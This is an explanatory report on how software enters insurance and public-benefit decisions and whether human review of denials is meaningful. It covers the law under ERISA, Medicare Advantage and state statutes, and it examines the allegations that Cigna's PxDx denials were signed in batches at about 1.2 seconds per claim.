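# Whether automated benefit decisions receive meaningful human review

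## How does a computer enter a benefit decision, and where does a person come in?

A benefit determination is a decision to grant, reduce, end or refuse a payment or service that a person claims under an insurance plan or a public program. Health insurers decide on scans, drugs, surgery and weeks of nursing care. Public agencies decide on food assistance, disability payments and help at home. Both now use software for part of the work, and both usually say that a person makes the final decision to deny. How much this should reassure a claimant depends on what that person does, which can range from reading the whole file and disagreeing with the software to signing whatever the software has prepared.

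### Two claims, step by step

When a doctor orders an MRI scan, many health plans require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve the scan before the clinic performs it. The insurer usually decides whether the scan is medically necessary for that patient. The request consists of diagnosis codes and supporting documents, and *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) points out that a coverage rule can use only the information in the request. In that paper's example, an AI system on the doctor's side assigns probabilities to several possible diagnoses. The two diagnoses coded on the request account for 70 percent of the probability. The request omits the other 30 percent, so no one at the insurer sees it.

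At the insurer, software often checks the request first and may approve it immediately. Otherwise the request goes to staff. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do health administration, describes the usual order of review. A nurse compares the request with clinical criteria and can approve it, hold it for more information or pass it to a physician, whom insurers call a medical director. The physician reviews the requests that the nurse could not approve, and may call the doctor who ordered the scan before deciding. If the request is denied, the insurer sends a letter, and the patient or the clinic can appeal.

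The same question can come up later. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, explains that insurers also review care while the patient is receiving it and again afterward, when the bill comes in. A refusal before the scan can keep it from happening, while one after the scan can leave somebody with an unpaid bill.

When a household applies for SNAP, the United States food assistance program, a state caseworker processes the application. Under the procedure that *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates, an experienced colleague then rechecks some cases before any benefits go out, perhaps looking only at the income figures, and returns any case with an error to the original caseworker. States generally lack the staff to recheck every case, so software selects which ones to recheck. It may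 score each case for the risk of a payment error or flag one specific suspected mistake. A person has handled the whole file before the software is used, whereas with the MRI request the software can come first.

### What the software does

The simplest kind of system is a screening tool, which checks a claim against fixed rules, such as a list of the diagnoses that justify a procedure. The best-known example is Cigna's PxDx. Its algorithm flags mismatches, and former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors involved see no patient records. Rules like these are old and don't require machine learning.

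A prediction tool uses data on past cases to estimate an outcome for a new one. For example, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care. It is part of the allegations against UnitedHealth and Humana, whose court cases are among those listed in *AI-Generated Denials* (2026). Other tools predict the decision itself. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, one insurer describes a product from the vendor Cohere. The product compares the patient with past requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the new request meets the test of medical necessity, and approves the request if the probability is above a set threshold. This approach depends on the quality of the past decisions. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health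 policy at Stanford, told KFF Health News that training on today's decisions could "replicate a bad human system".

Fraud and risk flags, such as the SNAP risk score, indicate only whether somebody should take a second look at a case. Of the 76 companies in the NAIC survey that sell individual health policies, 38 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to refer claims for possible fraud. A flag does not determine whether the claimant is entitled to benefits, but it can delay payment.

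Other tools generate text. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools for insurers often produce recommendations and correspondence about a request. Companies told NAIC about software that extracts information from scanned records for a clinician to read, and about plans to summarize clinical notes. Such tools have no formal part in the decision, but they produce the text that the decision-maker reads.

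### Where the person stands

A person may come in before the tool runs, like the SNAP caseworker or the manager who sets an approval threshold and never sees a claim. A person may also come in between the output and the decision. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines two terms for hospital care that also roughly fit insurance. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a "human on the loop", the software acts first, and staff monitor it afterwards and handle the exceptions. Automatic approvals resemble the second arrangement, and insurers say that denials follow the first.

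Finally, a person may look at the case only on appeal. Most denials then go unexamined, because patients appeal only a small fraction of them, as Mello and colleagues note.

Position alone doesn't make a review real, however. Meaningful human review, as the term is used here, is consideration of the individual case by a competent person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Each part can fail separately:

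- **Competence** depends on the question. An eye surgeon may be a poor judge of a request for spinal surgery.
- **Information** means access to the patient's or claimant's file, in addition to whatever the software made of it.
- **Time** means enough of it to read the parts of the file that matter.
- **Authority** means that the reviewer can say yes against the tool's advice without paying for it. Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely.
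- **Attention to the individual case** is what the other four make possible, and they don't guarantee it. A well-qualified doctor with the full file and a free afternoon can still click through.

The last item involves automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* lists incentives, along with time and expertise, among the things reviewers may lack. Including incentives seems right, because a reviewer can have all five and still have good reasons not to use them.

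The clearest contrast is batch sign-off, in which a reviewer makes many proposed denials final with one action. The reviewer could conceivably have read every file beforehand, but the signature is not evidence of that. According to KFF, the United States Department of Labor made a similar allegation against a large claims administrator, saying it automatically denied claims in bulk without individually evaluating medical necessity. The parties settled, and a fund now compensates patients for improper denials. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and a very simple program can cause the same problem.

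### "AI never denies care"

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have said much the same, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Several companies told the NAIC more specifically that their vendors may automate approvals but not denials.

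This can be literally true, but it leaves out routing, in which the software chooses which cases to approve at once and which to send to a person. A request the software approves cannot end in a medical denial at that stage, so every such denial comes from the cases sent to a person. Whoever sets the software controls how many cases that is. Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she speaks for the other side of the dispute, but her point about the mechanism still holds.

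An insurer can increase denials by changing a software setting, even if a doctor makes every denial. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests, software approves 800, and doctors deny a quarter of the remaining 200, or 50. The insurer then raises the approval threshold so that the software approves only 600. The 200 additional requests that go to doctors are easier cases, and doctors deny only a tenth of them, or 20. Total denials rise from 50 to 70.

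Something like this may have happened at EviCore, a company that reviews prior authorization requests for insurers. ProPublica reported in 2024 that EviCore's algorithm can approve requests but not deny them, and that only doctors issue final denials. Five former employees said the company can adjust the algorithm to send more requests to review, which raises the chance of denials. One of the reporters told Marketplace that this is because people look more closely and find things the algorithm would miss. Cigna responded on EviCore's behalf, in a statement reprinted by the newsletter somepeopleeverybody, that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". Cigna's statement and the former employees' account can both be true, because an algorithm that only approves requests still determines how many are left for people to review.

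Sending a doubtful case to a doctor is what critics of automation ask for, and the doctor may rightly find that the patient doesn't need the scan. Sutter said she was not accusing physicians of bias. She wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for the requests that the software routes to clinicians and for the rest. Those figures would help, but a higher denial rate among the routed cases would prove little, since they are supposed to be the harder ones. A better test would be how denials change when an insurer moves the threshold and the mix of patients stays the same.

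Besides routing cases to reviewers, software can determine what a reviewer sees of each case. For example, a summary of a long file might leave out the only note recording that the patient has already tried physiotherapy and it failed. A conscientious doctor who relies on that summary may then agree to a denial that the full file would not support. Mello and colleagues also worry that a summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-made summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this would save less time. Their worry is plausible, but they acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how these tools perform in insurance.

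### Why insurers want it

Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits under federal rules, approved more than 93 percent of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. For most of those patients, the review meant waiting for an approval. Software that quickly approves obvious requests removes that wait and leaves staff more time for difficult cases. Even Sutter gives an example. Her company and a national insurer process radiology requests with no human involvement on either side. She told TechTarget that answers come back within an hour and cited the company's own figure for its product in this one specialty, a "92% success rate".

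Consistency is another argument. Two nurses may read the same criterion differently, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same data. (It will also repeat the same mistake, every time.)

In 2026, executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI to make coverage decisions would help them save money, KFF Health News reported. The savings could come from staff hours or from care that the insurer no longer pays for, and these would affect patients quite differently. According to Stanford Health Policy, Mello complains that insurers call the criticism unfair but haven't shared the information that would show whether AI benefits their customers.

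The federal government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, the part of the program it runs directly. Its WISeR model combines AI with human clinical review for selected services, according to *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026). KFF reports that the test covers six states.

### How common the tools are

The usual figure is that 84 percent of health insurers use AI. It comes from an NAIC survey in which 16 states collected answers from 93 mostly large companies in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those companies, 78 used AI or machine learning. The survey counted any use in their health insurance operations, even in marketing. It also excluded scorecards that apply fixed rules, so an insurer with only a simple screening tool could truthfully answer no. The 84 percent therefore doesn't measure how many insurers use AI in coverage decisions, or how many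 use automation of any kind.

The answers about individual policies are more informative. The table's first column of numbers includes companies that were only planning or exploring a use.

| Use of AI, 76 companies with individual policies | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| To decide whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| To review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
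| To review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

The survey's summary describes the third row as showing that 12 percent of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations". That figure represents nine of 76 companies, but five of the nine were still at the research stage. The other four had systems in production that review requests for denial, which partly conflicts with the industry's general assurance. The survey does not include details of what those four systems do or whether a doctor reviews the requests afterward.

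Other figures from the same survey differ. Mello and colleagues cite 37 percent of insurers using AI for prior authorization, 44 percent for deciding claims and 56 percent for utilization management, the broader process of checking whether care is necessary. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys 2025), the regulators' memo on the results, gives 29 percent for prior authorization. One survey table lists only 18 companies with prior authorization tools in production, fewer than the 29 companies in the table above. The questions and denominators vary, and the numbers don't fully reconcile. The survey also didn't cover Medicare Advantage, the market at issue in the suits against UnitedHealth and Humana.

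NAIC also asked how much of the companies' AI runs with no human intervention. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 put the share at zero, though some respondents explained that they don't use AI for decisions at all. Fifty-seven reported having at least some algorithms that suggest an answer but leave the decision to a person. This category doesn't distinguish between a doctor who spends an hour on a file and one who signs a batch of them.

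## What must a reviewer do under United States law?

No single United States law sets out how an insurer's doctor must review a claim. Federal rules govern most employer plans, Medicare Advantage, and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. State rules govern the insurance people buy for themselves and part of the employer market. Most of these rules specify who decides, at least at some stage, but fewer specify what that person must read first. A reading requirement matters more when a doctor signs whatever the software proposes.

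### Employer plans

ERISA, the federal law on employer benefits, gives a claimant two rights after a denial. The plan must give "specific reasons" in writing, and it must have a named fiduciary give the denial a "full and fair review" (statute reprinted in Federal Register, 2000). A named fiduciary is a person or body that the plan makes responsible for running it. The requirement of a full and fair review therefore applies only to the appeal.

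The Labor Department regulation *Claims procedure*, published in eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), doesn't require anyone with medical training to take part in the first decision on a health claim. It requires the plan to have reasonable procedures, with safeguards to verify that decisions follow the plan documents and, where appropriate, treat similar claimants alike. A program with fixed rules could do well at such consistency. The regulation doesn't expressly stop an employer plan from letting software issue the first denial.

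At this stage the regulation mainly requires a written record. The denial notice must give the specific reasons and cite the plan provisions behind them. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must supply the rule or offer a free copy. If it found the care medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgment, "applying the terms of the plan to the claimant's medical circumstances", or offer to explain it on request. This last requirement comes closest to requiring individual consideration. A plan that had compared only two codes would struggle to write such an explanation honestly, but the plan doesn't have to write one until a claimant asks.

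The rules are stricter on appeal. A claimant in a health plan has at least 180 days to appeal and can submit new documents, all of which the reviewer must consider. The reviewer may not defer to the first decision, and can't be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. If the denial involved medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with training and experience in the relevant field. That professional must be new to the case and independent of anyone the plan consulted for the first decision. But the reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, and the regulation doesn't specify what the consulted professional must read.

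These safeguards separate the second reviewer from the first, but not clearly from the software. Suppose a tool recommends a denial, a doctor adopts it, and a different doctor sees the same recommendation on appeal. The regulation bars the second doctor from deferring to the first decision, but it doesn't require the plan to hide the tool's recommendation. The Labor Department adopted these rules in 2000 with human colleagues in mind, and it is easier to make a reviewer independent of a colleague than of a program they both use.

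Claimants may be able to find out about the tool. If they ask, the plan must give them every document relevant to the claim, free of charge. A document counts as relevant if the plan generated it while deciding the claim, even if the plan didn't rely on it. A score or recommendation for that claim seems to fit this definition, and records showing whether the plan followed its own safeguards might too. Access to the model behind the score is more doubtful, because a plan could argue that a trained model isn't a rule, guideline or protocol.

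The regulation sets stricter rules for plans that pay disability benefits. When such a plan disagrees with the claimant's doctors, the denial notice must explain why. Before the plan denies an appeal based on new evidence, it must show the claimant that evidence and allow time for a response. It also may not hire, pay or promote reviewers according to how likely they are to support denials. A companion regulation under the Affordable Care Act extends this last rule to most health plans. Neither regulation limits how many cases a plan may give one reviewer in a day.

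### What happens when an employer plan gets the procedure wrong

Claimants normally have to finish the plan's appeals before they go to court. Under the claims regulation (eCFR), they can sue sooner if the plan failed to establish or follow a proper procedure. Since the Supreme Court decided *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), judges decide a benefit claim afresh unless the plan document gives the administrator discretion. If it does, as many do, the judge defers to the plan and asks only whether its decision was reasonable, which is a much easier test for the plan to pass.

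Appeals courts disagree about when a plan loses this deference for failing to follow proper procedure. In *Halo v. Yale Health Plan* (2016), the Second Circuit held that a plan that breaks the claims regulation loses deference unless it can show that the lapse was inadvertent and harmless. The Ninth Circuit had been more lenient in *Abatie v. Alta Health* (2006), reserving review without any deference for flagrant violations and telling judges to weigh lesser ones along with the other facts. For disability claims, the regulation itself takes the stricter approach. If the plan doesn't strictly follow the rules and the claimant sues, the law treats the claim as denied without any exercise of discretion, except for minor lapses that meet several conditions.

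The court often sends the claim back. In one disability case, the administrator withheld an independent medical examiner's report that the claimant had asked for. The appeals court held that she hadn't received a full and fair review and returned the case with instructions. A claimant who wins this way gets a new decision, which may be another denial. An ERISA suit over a denied claim can generally recover the benefit and perhaps legal fees, but not compensation for harm caused by delay. So the usual risk for a plan that skimps on review is having to do a proper one later. That seems a weak deterrent, especially when so few patients appeal.

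### Medicare Advantage

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse a service, wholly or partly, as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the initial decision before the plan issues it. This requirement appears in *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the rules from May 2025. The reviewer needs a current license and expertise in a field appropriate to the service, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, but doesn't always have to share the treating doctor's specialty. The plan must also employ a medical director, a licensed physician who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all its decisions about medical necessity.

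A separate rule covers the substance of the decision. Under eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the plan must base a finding on medical necessity on all of the following:

- Medicare's coverage criteria, and whether the service is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute
- the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes
- the medical director's involvement, where appropriate

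The plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the evidence for them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set the current wording of both rules in *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023) and has applied the new provisions to coverage since January 2024.

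Together, the two rules describe something close to a real review. But they require the plan to consider the clinical notes and the clinician to review the denial. A plan could therefore argue that a nurse or a program had already considered the notes, and that the physician needed only to check the result. The rules are probably better read to mean that reviewing a medical decision includes reviewing the material it must rest on. The text doesn't quite say so, and the outcome of a dispute about a doctor who never opened the file could depend on this interpretation.

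Neither rule mentions software. CMS's memo to the plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), allows a plan to use an algorithm or AI to assist with coverage decisions, but the plan remains responsible for following every rule that would otherwise apply. An algorithm that decides from a larger data set "instead of" the patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes doesn't comply.

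The memo's main example concerns care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Suppose a prediction tool estimates that a patient will need 17 days. The plan may use the estimate to prepare for her discharge, but it may not end coverage on day 17 because of the estimate alone. Before the plan sends notice that coverage is ending, somebody must reassess her condition and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If she uses the fast-track appeal, the plan has to prove that its decision was correct. Under similar reasoning in the memo, a plan may not refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone.

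CMS also doesn't allow AI tools to shift a plan's published criteria as they process more data, because those criteria are fixed. A model that gradually became stricter about nursing care, with no change in the published policy, would break this rule even if a physician signed every denial. A reviewer looking at one file at a time would be unlikely to notice the change.

The memo is more specific about individual patients than anything in the ERISA regulation, but it restricts the use of a predicted discharge date only when that date "alone" is the basis for a decision. A reviewer may look at the date while reassessing the patient. Even if it influences her judgment, the plan has followed the memo as long as the reassessment took place and supports the decision.

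The memo also explains existing rules without adding to them. In late 2024 CMS proposed a regulation requiring plans that use AI to provide equitable access to services, but the final rule of April 2025 left it out. As of July 2026, the eCFR paragraphs on coverage criteria and medical necessity still contain nothing about algorithms.

The rule for Medicaid plans run by private companies is shorter and in one respect stricter. The contract terms in eCFR require an individual with appropriate expertise in the patient's medical, behavioral or long-term care needs to make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the provider asked for, whereas a Medicare Advantage clinician has to review the denial. This difference may not change much in practice, but it makes it harder for a Medicaid plan to describe the person as a check on a decision the software has already made.

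### What the states have added

Several states have added provisions on software to their insurance laws. California also has an older rule, section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, which is at issue in the suit against Cigna. The table covers the rules most relevant to denials for lack of medical necessity.

| Law | Who may deny, or what the tool may not do | What the decision must rest on |
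|---|---|---|
| California, section 1367.01(e) | Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny | Not specified in this paragraph |
| California SB 1120 (2024) | The tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a competent licensed professional decides | The provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances |
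| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review each denial individually | Independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly | Not specified in the ban itself |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | The tool may not deny, delay or change care | The patient's history and individual circumstances, and not group data alone |
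| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Not specified in the ban itself |

SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's law in July 2026. The laws also differ in the record they require. In California, a denial sent to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible for it and give a telephone number so that the doctor can call to dispute it. The name shows who is accountable but not what that person looked at. SB 1120 also lets state regulators inspect the insurer's tools, and the Texas law lets the insurance commissioner audit them.

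### One signature under three kinds of law

Suppose a screening tool proposes denying a request because the diagnosis code isn't on its list for the procedure. A physician looks at the diagnosis and procedure codes and the proposed denial, then signs it without opening anything else.

Nebraska forbids insurers from using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. An insurer will argue that the physician's decision was a second basis. A patient's lawyer will reply that the physician added nothing, so the tool's output was the only basis. The lawyer seems to have the stronger argument, but has to prove what the physician considered, or at least what the physician saw on the screen. The insurer can also argue that the ban doesn't apply, because a list of codes may not count as an AI-based algorithm.

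Texas goes further and forbids the tool from making the denial even in part. Its definition takes in algorithms that merely suggest or recommend a decision, so the simplicity of the tool probably wouldn't save the insurer. What remains unclear is whether a tool that proposes a denial has partly *made* it. If it has, the signature in the example is unlawful. But so, perhaps, is a denial by a careful doctor who started from the same proposal, read the whole file for half an hour and agreed. If it hasn't, the ban catches little beyond denials that no person touches. A court could look for a middle position and ask how much the proposal influenced the doctor, which would bring back the problem of proof. (California's law also contains the words "in whole or in part", but there they describe how far the denial rests on medical necessity. They don't describe the tool's share in the decision.)

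The third approach requires a clinician to review each denial. Section 1367.01(e) is an example, and on a narrow reading the physician's signature satisfies it, because a licensed and competent person issued the denial. Arizona's law is stricter. Signing denials in batches would be hard to reconcile with its requirement of individual review, and a doctor who simply accepts the tool's proposal has relied solely on a recommendation, which the law prohibits. The doctor in the example might still claim to have used independent judgment on the two codes. That claim has some basis, since some mismatches are obvious, but a doctor can't know from the codes alone whether the notes contain a good reason for an unusual request.

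The example fails most clearly under SB 1120, mainly because the law requires the professional to consider the patient's clinical history, which two codes don't provide, and less because of its restriction on the tool. The Medicare Advantage rules lead to nearly the same result because they require review of the clinical notes, though it is disputed whether the physician must read them personally. Listing the required material also makes compliance much easier to check, because an investigator can find out whether somebody opened a file but usually has to infer sole reliance or independent judgment.

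An insurer may be able to avoid all three approaches by labeling the denial differently, because most of these duties apply to denials for lack of medical necessity. If the insurer says that the policy doesn't cover a procedure for a particular diagnosis, it may call the denial a matter of contract terms or billing that involves no medical judgment. This is sometimes right, as when a policy excludes all cosmetic surgery. It is less convincing when the denial is based on a list of accepted diagnoses, because somebody made a medical judgment when drawing up the list.

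None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so the physician's speed wouldn't be a violation in itself, though a very short review can be evidence that the doctor didn't consider what the law requires. The federal rules set only maximums. Under the ERISA regulation, a health plan has 72 hours for an urgent claim, 15 days for other requests made before treatment and 30 days for claims made afterward, with extensions in some cases. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven days, down from 14, to answer a standard request for a service that needs prior authorization. Patients gain from faster answers, but a plan that meets the shorter deadline without more staff will have less time for each file.

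### Where state law stops

Two neighbors in Sacramento might carry cards from the same insurer but have different protection under SB 1120. The law protects the one who works for a small firm that buys a policy from the insurer, but not the one who works for a large company that pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires the insurer only to process claims. The same tool and the same doctor might handle both of their requests.

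ERISA causes this difference. It overrides state laws that relate to employer benefit plans but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. The federal claims regulation in eCFR also leaves state insurance law in place unless it prevents a plan from meeting a federal requirement. A state can therefore regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. But if the employer pays for the benefits itself, ERISA doesn't let the state treat the plan as an insurer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990). Most Americans with coverage through a private employer are in these self-funded plans, so their first denials come under the federal regulation, which doesn't require a clinician at that stage.

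State laws on AI denials generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans either. Congress gave federal standards priority for those plans and left states little to regulate beyond licensing and solvency. The laws in the table therefore apply mainly to individual policies and to employer plans that buy insurance. An insurer could follow the strictest state's law everywhere because one process is simpler to run, but it isn't required to.

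The federal government has also tried to restrict state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and made some federal broadband money depend on whether a state has such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

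Insurance laws may be harder to displace than other state AI laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute doesn't override state regulation of the business of insurance unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could meet that condition in one sentence, and lawyers could dispute whether claims review is part of the business of insurance. A federal ban on AI rules would directly threaten the Texas law, because its prohibition is about automated systems. But Section 1367.01(e) restricts who may deny care, with or without a computer, and Arizona's duty of independent judgment applies to a recommendation from any source. A legislature worried about federal override therefore has good reason to regulate the doctor's review without mentioning software.

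## Can a doctor review a claim in 1.2 seconds?

Former Cigna employees say its doctors denied claims without opening the patient's file. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with the news outlet The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna says the figure is wrong. Lawsuits in California and Connecticut depend partly on how those doctors worked, and neither court has ruled on the merits.

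### What the screen does

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, runs after the patient has had the treatment. If a clinic bills for a vitamin D test, for example, the bill has a code for the test and a code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna says on its website that the software compares the two with its published coverage policies, which list more than 200 diagnoses that justify this test. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, who can deny it as medically unnecessary. Cigna uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, including dermabrasion and chemical peels.

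Accounts of what the medical director sees overlap despite the dispute. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the California case, Cigna's lawyers list the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. Neither account includes the patient's medical records. The disagreement is mostly about whether the doctors looked at the limited information they had.

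Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. Cigna says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The California plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the batches ran to hundreds or thousands. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

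Cigna designed PxDx this way because of cost. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who became Cigna's chief medical officer, helped develop it after building something similar at UnitedHealthcare. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial through the usual nurse and medical director can cost a few hundred dollars. It was therefore cheaper to pay small claims than to deny them through that process.

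In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. In an internal presentation that year, it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, though an ordinary review could have cost more than $135. The presentation doesn't show that the denials were wrong, but on these figures the change made financial sense only if the doctors spent very little time on each one.

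A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it.

### The figures behind the 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet scorecard. One column, headed "PxDx", listed the number of cases each doctor had handled, all of them denials according to former Cigna doctors. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, with an average time of 1.2 seconds per case. ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time, and Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

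At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. If doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

The scorecard totals that ProPublica published for three medical directors add up to about 264,000, so these three apparently issued most of the denials. The last column assumes that each doctor worked 320 hours in two months and spent all of them on denials.

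| Medical director | PxDx denials in two months, early 2022 | Most time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds |
| B | More than 80,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| C | More than 63,000 | 18.3 seconds |

ProPublica also reported that doctor A denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. In a 160-hour month, that leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim, and even a 250-hour month allows only 15. This limit is more reliable than the 1.2-second average because it depends only on the number of denials and the hours worked. It would hold even if the review times in Cigna's documents were wrong, as long as the counts were right.

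The 1.2-second average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. They could have spent all 100 hours on 1,000 difficult claims, at six minutes each, and signed the other 299,000 without looking at them. But 100 hours is only 6,000 minutes, so at most 6,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 2 percent, could have received a full minute. If the clock ran only while a batch was open on the screen, the average also leaves out any time a doctor spent studying the coverage policy beforehand. Nor does it show whether the denials were correct, since a quick decision can still be right.

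### Cigna's reply

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) formally denied in court that it is an "algorithm". Cigna is right that the tool is far simpler than what most people now call AI, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense. The label makes little difference to the California claim, because section 1367.01(e), the state rule on who may deny care, doesn't mention software.

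In the same court filing, Cigna also admits that it used PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". This admission may prove more important, because it will make it harder to argue that these denials were billing corrections that involved no medical judgment.

Cigna also says that PxDx can't stop anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. Clinics in Cigna's network aren't supposed to bill them for it. Both points reduce the harm, but neither shows whether a doctor considered the claim.

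Cigna says that 94 percent of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically. No doctor sees those claims. Doctors get the other 6 percent, and the useful number would be the share of those proposed denials that they overrode and paid. Cigna's website and press release don't give that number.

Cigna's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report* that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, would show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate, but they didn't offer another number. They also argued that the figure wouldn't help the plaintiffs even if it were right, because medical directors could rely on coverage policies that Cigna had already developed from peer-reviewed research.

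Muney's statements cause problems for both sides. In its motion to dismiss the California suit, Cigna (2024) cited ProPublica's report that he saw PxDx as just an inexpensive way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. But he also told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's description of individual review.

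### When do two codes settle a claim?

The argument about coverage policies deserves to be taken seriously. If Cigna's experts have already worked out from the research whether vitamin D testing helps people with a particular disease, the doctor only has to know which disease the patient has. A doctor who had to work that out for each claim would need far more than 1.2 seconds.

The codes are enough to decide a claim only if the list contains every diagnosis that justifies the test and the clinic chose a code that describes the patient accurately. The policy must also have no exceptions that depend on other facts, such as the patient's age or an earlier treatment. A chemical peel billed for a purely cosmetic complaint probably meets all of these conditions, so spending an hour on the file would not change the decision.

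Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, in a letter signed by a medical director. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was what would document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

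ProPublica doesn't say which diagnosis code the clinic used, so the list may have been too short or the clinic may have chosen the code poorly. Either way, the medical record contained the reason for the test.

However, the second Cigna doctor referred to van Terheyden's records and still upheld the denial. More time doesn't help if the reviewer applies a bad criterion, and with a better list, Cigna might have paid the claim without involving a doctor.

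Cigna has a quicker remedy for coding mistakes. The clinic can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, and the software approves payment if the new code matches. For a simple slip, this is probably more efficient than having a doctor search the records, but it leaves the patient or the clinic to find and fix the mistake. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

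Cigna's position has a problem that more evidence about timing won't resolve. If a mismatch between codes is enough to decide a claim, the software has in effect made the decision and the doctor's signature adds nothing. Otherwise, the doctor needs information that the codes don't contain.

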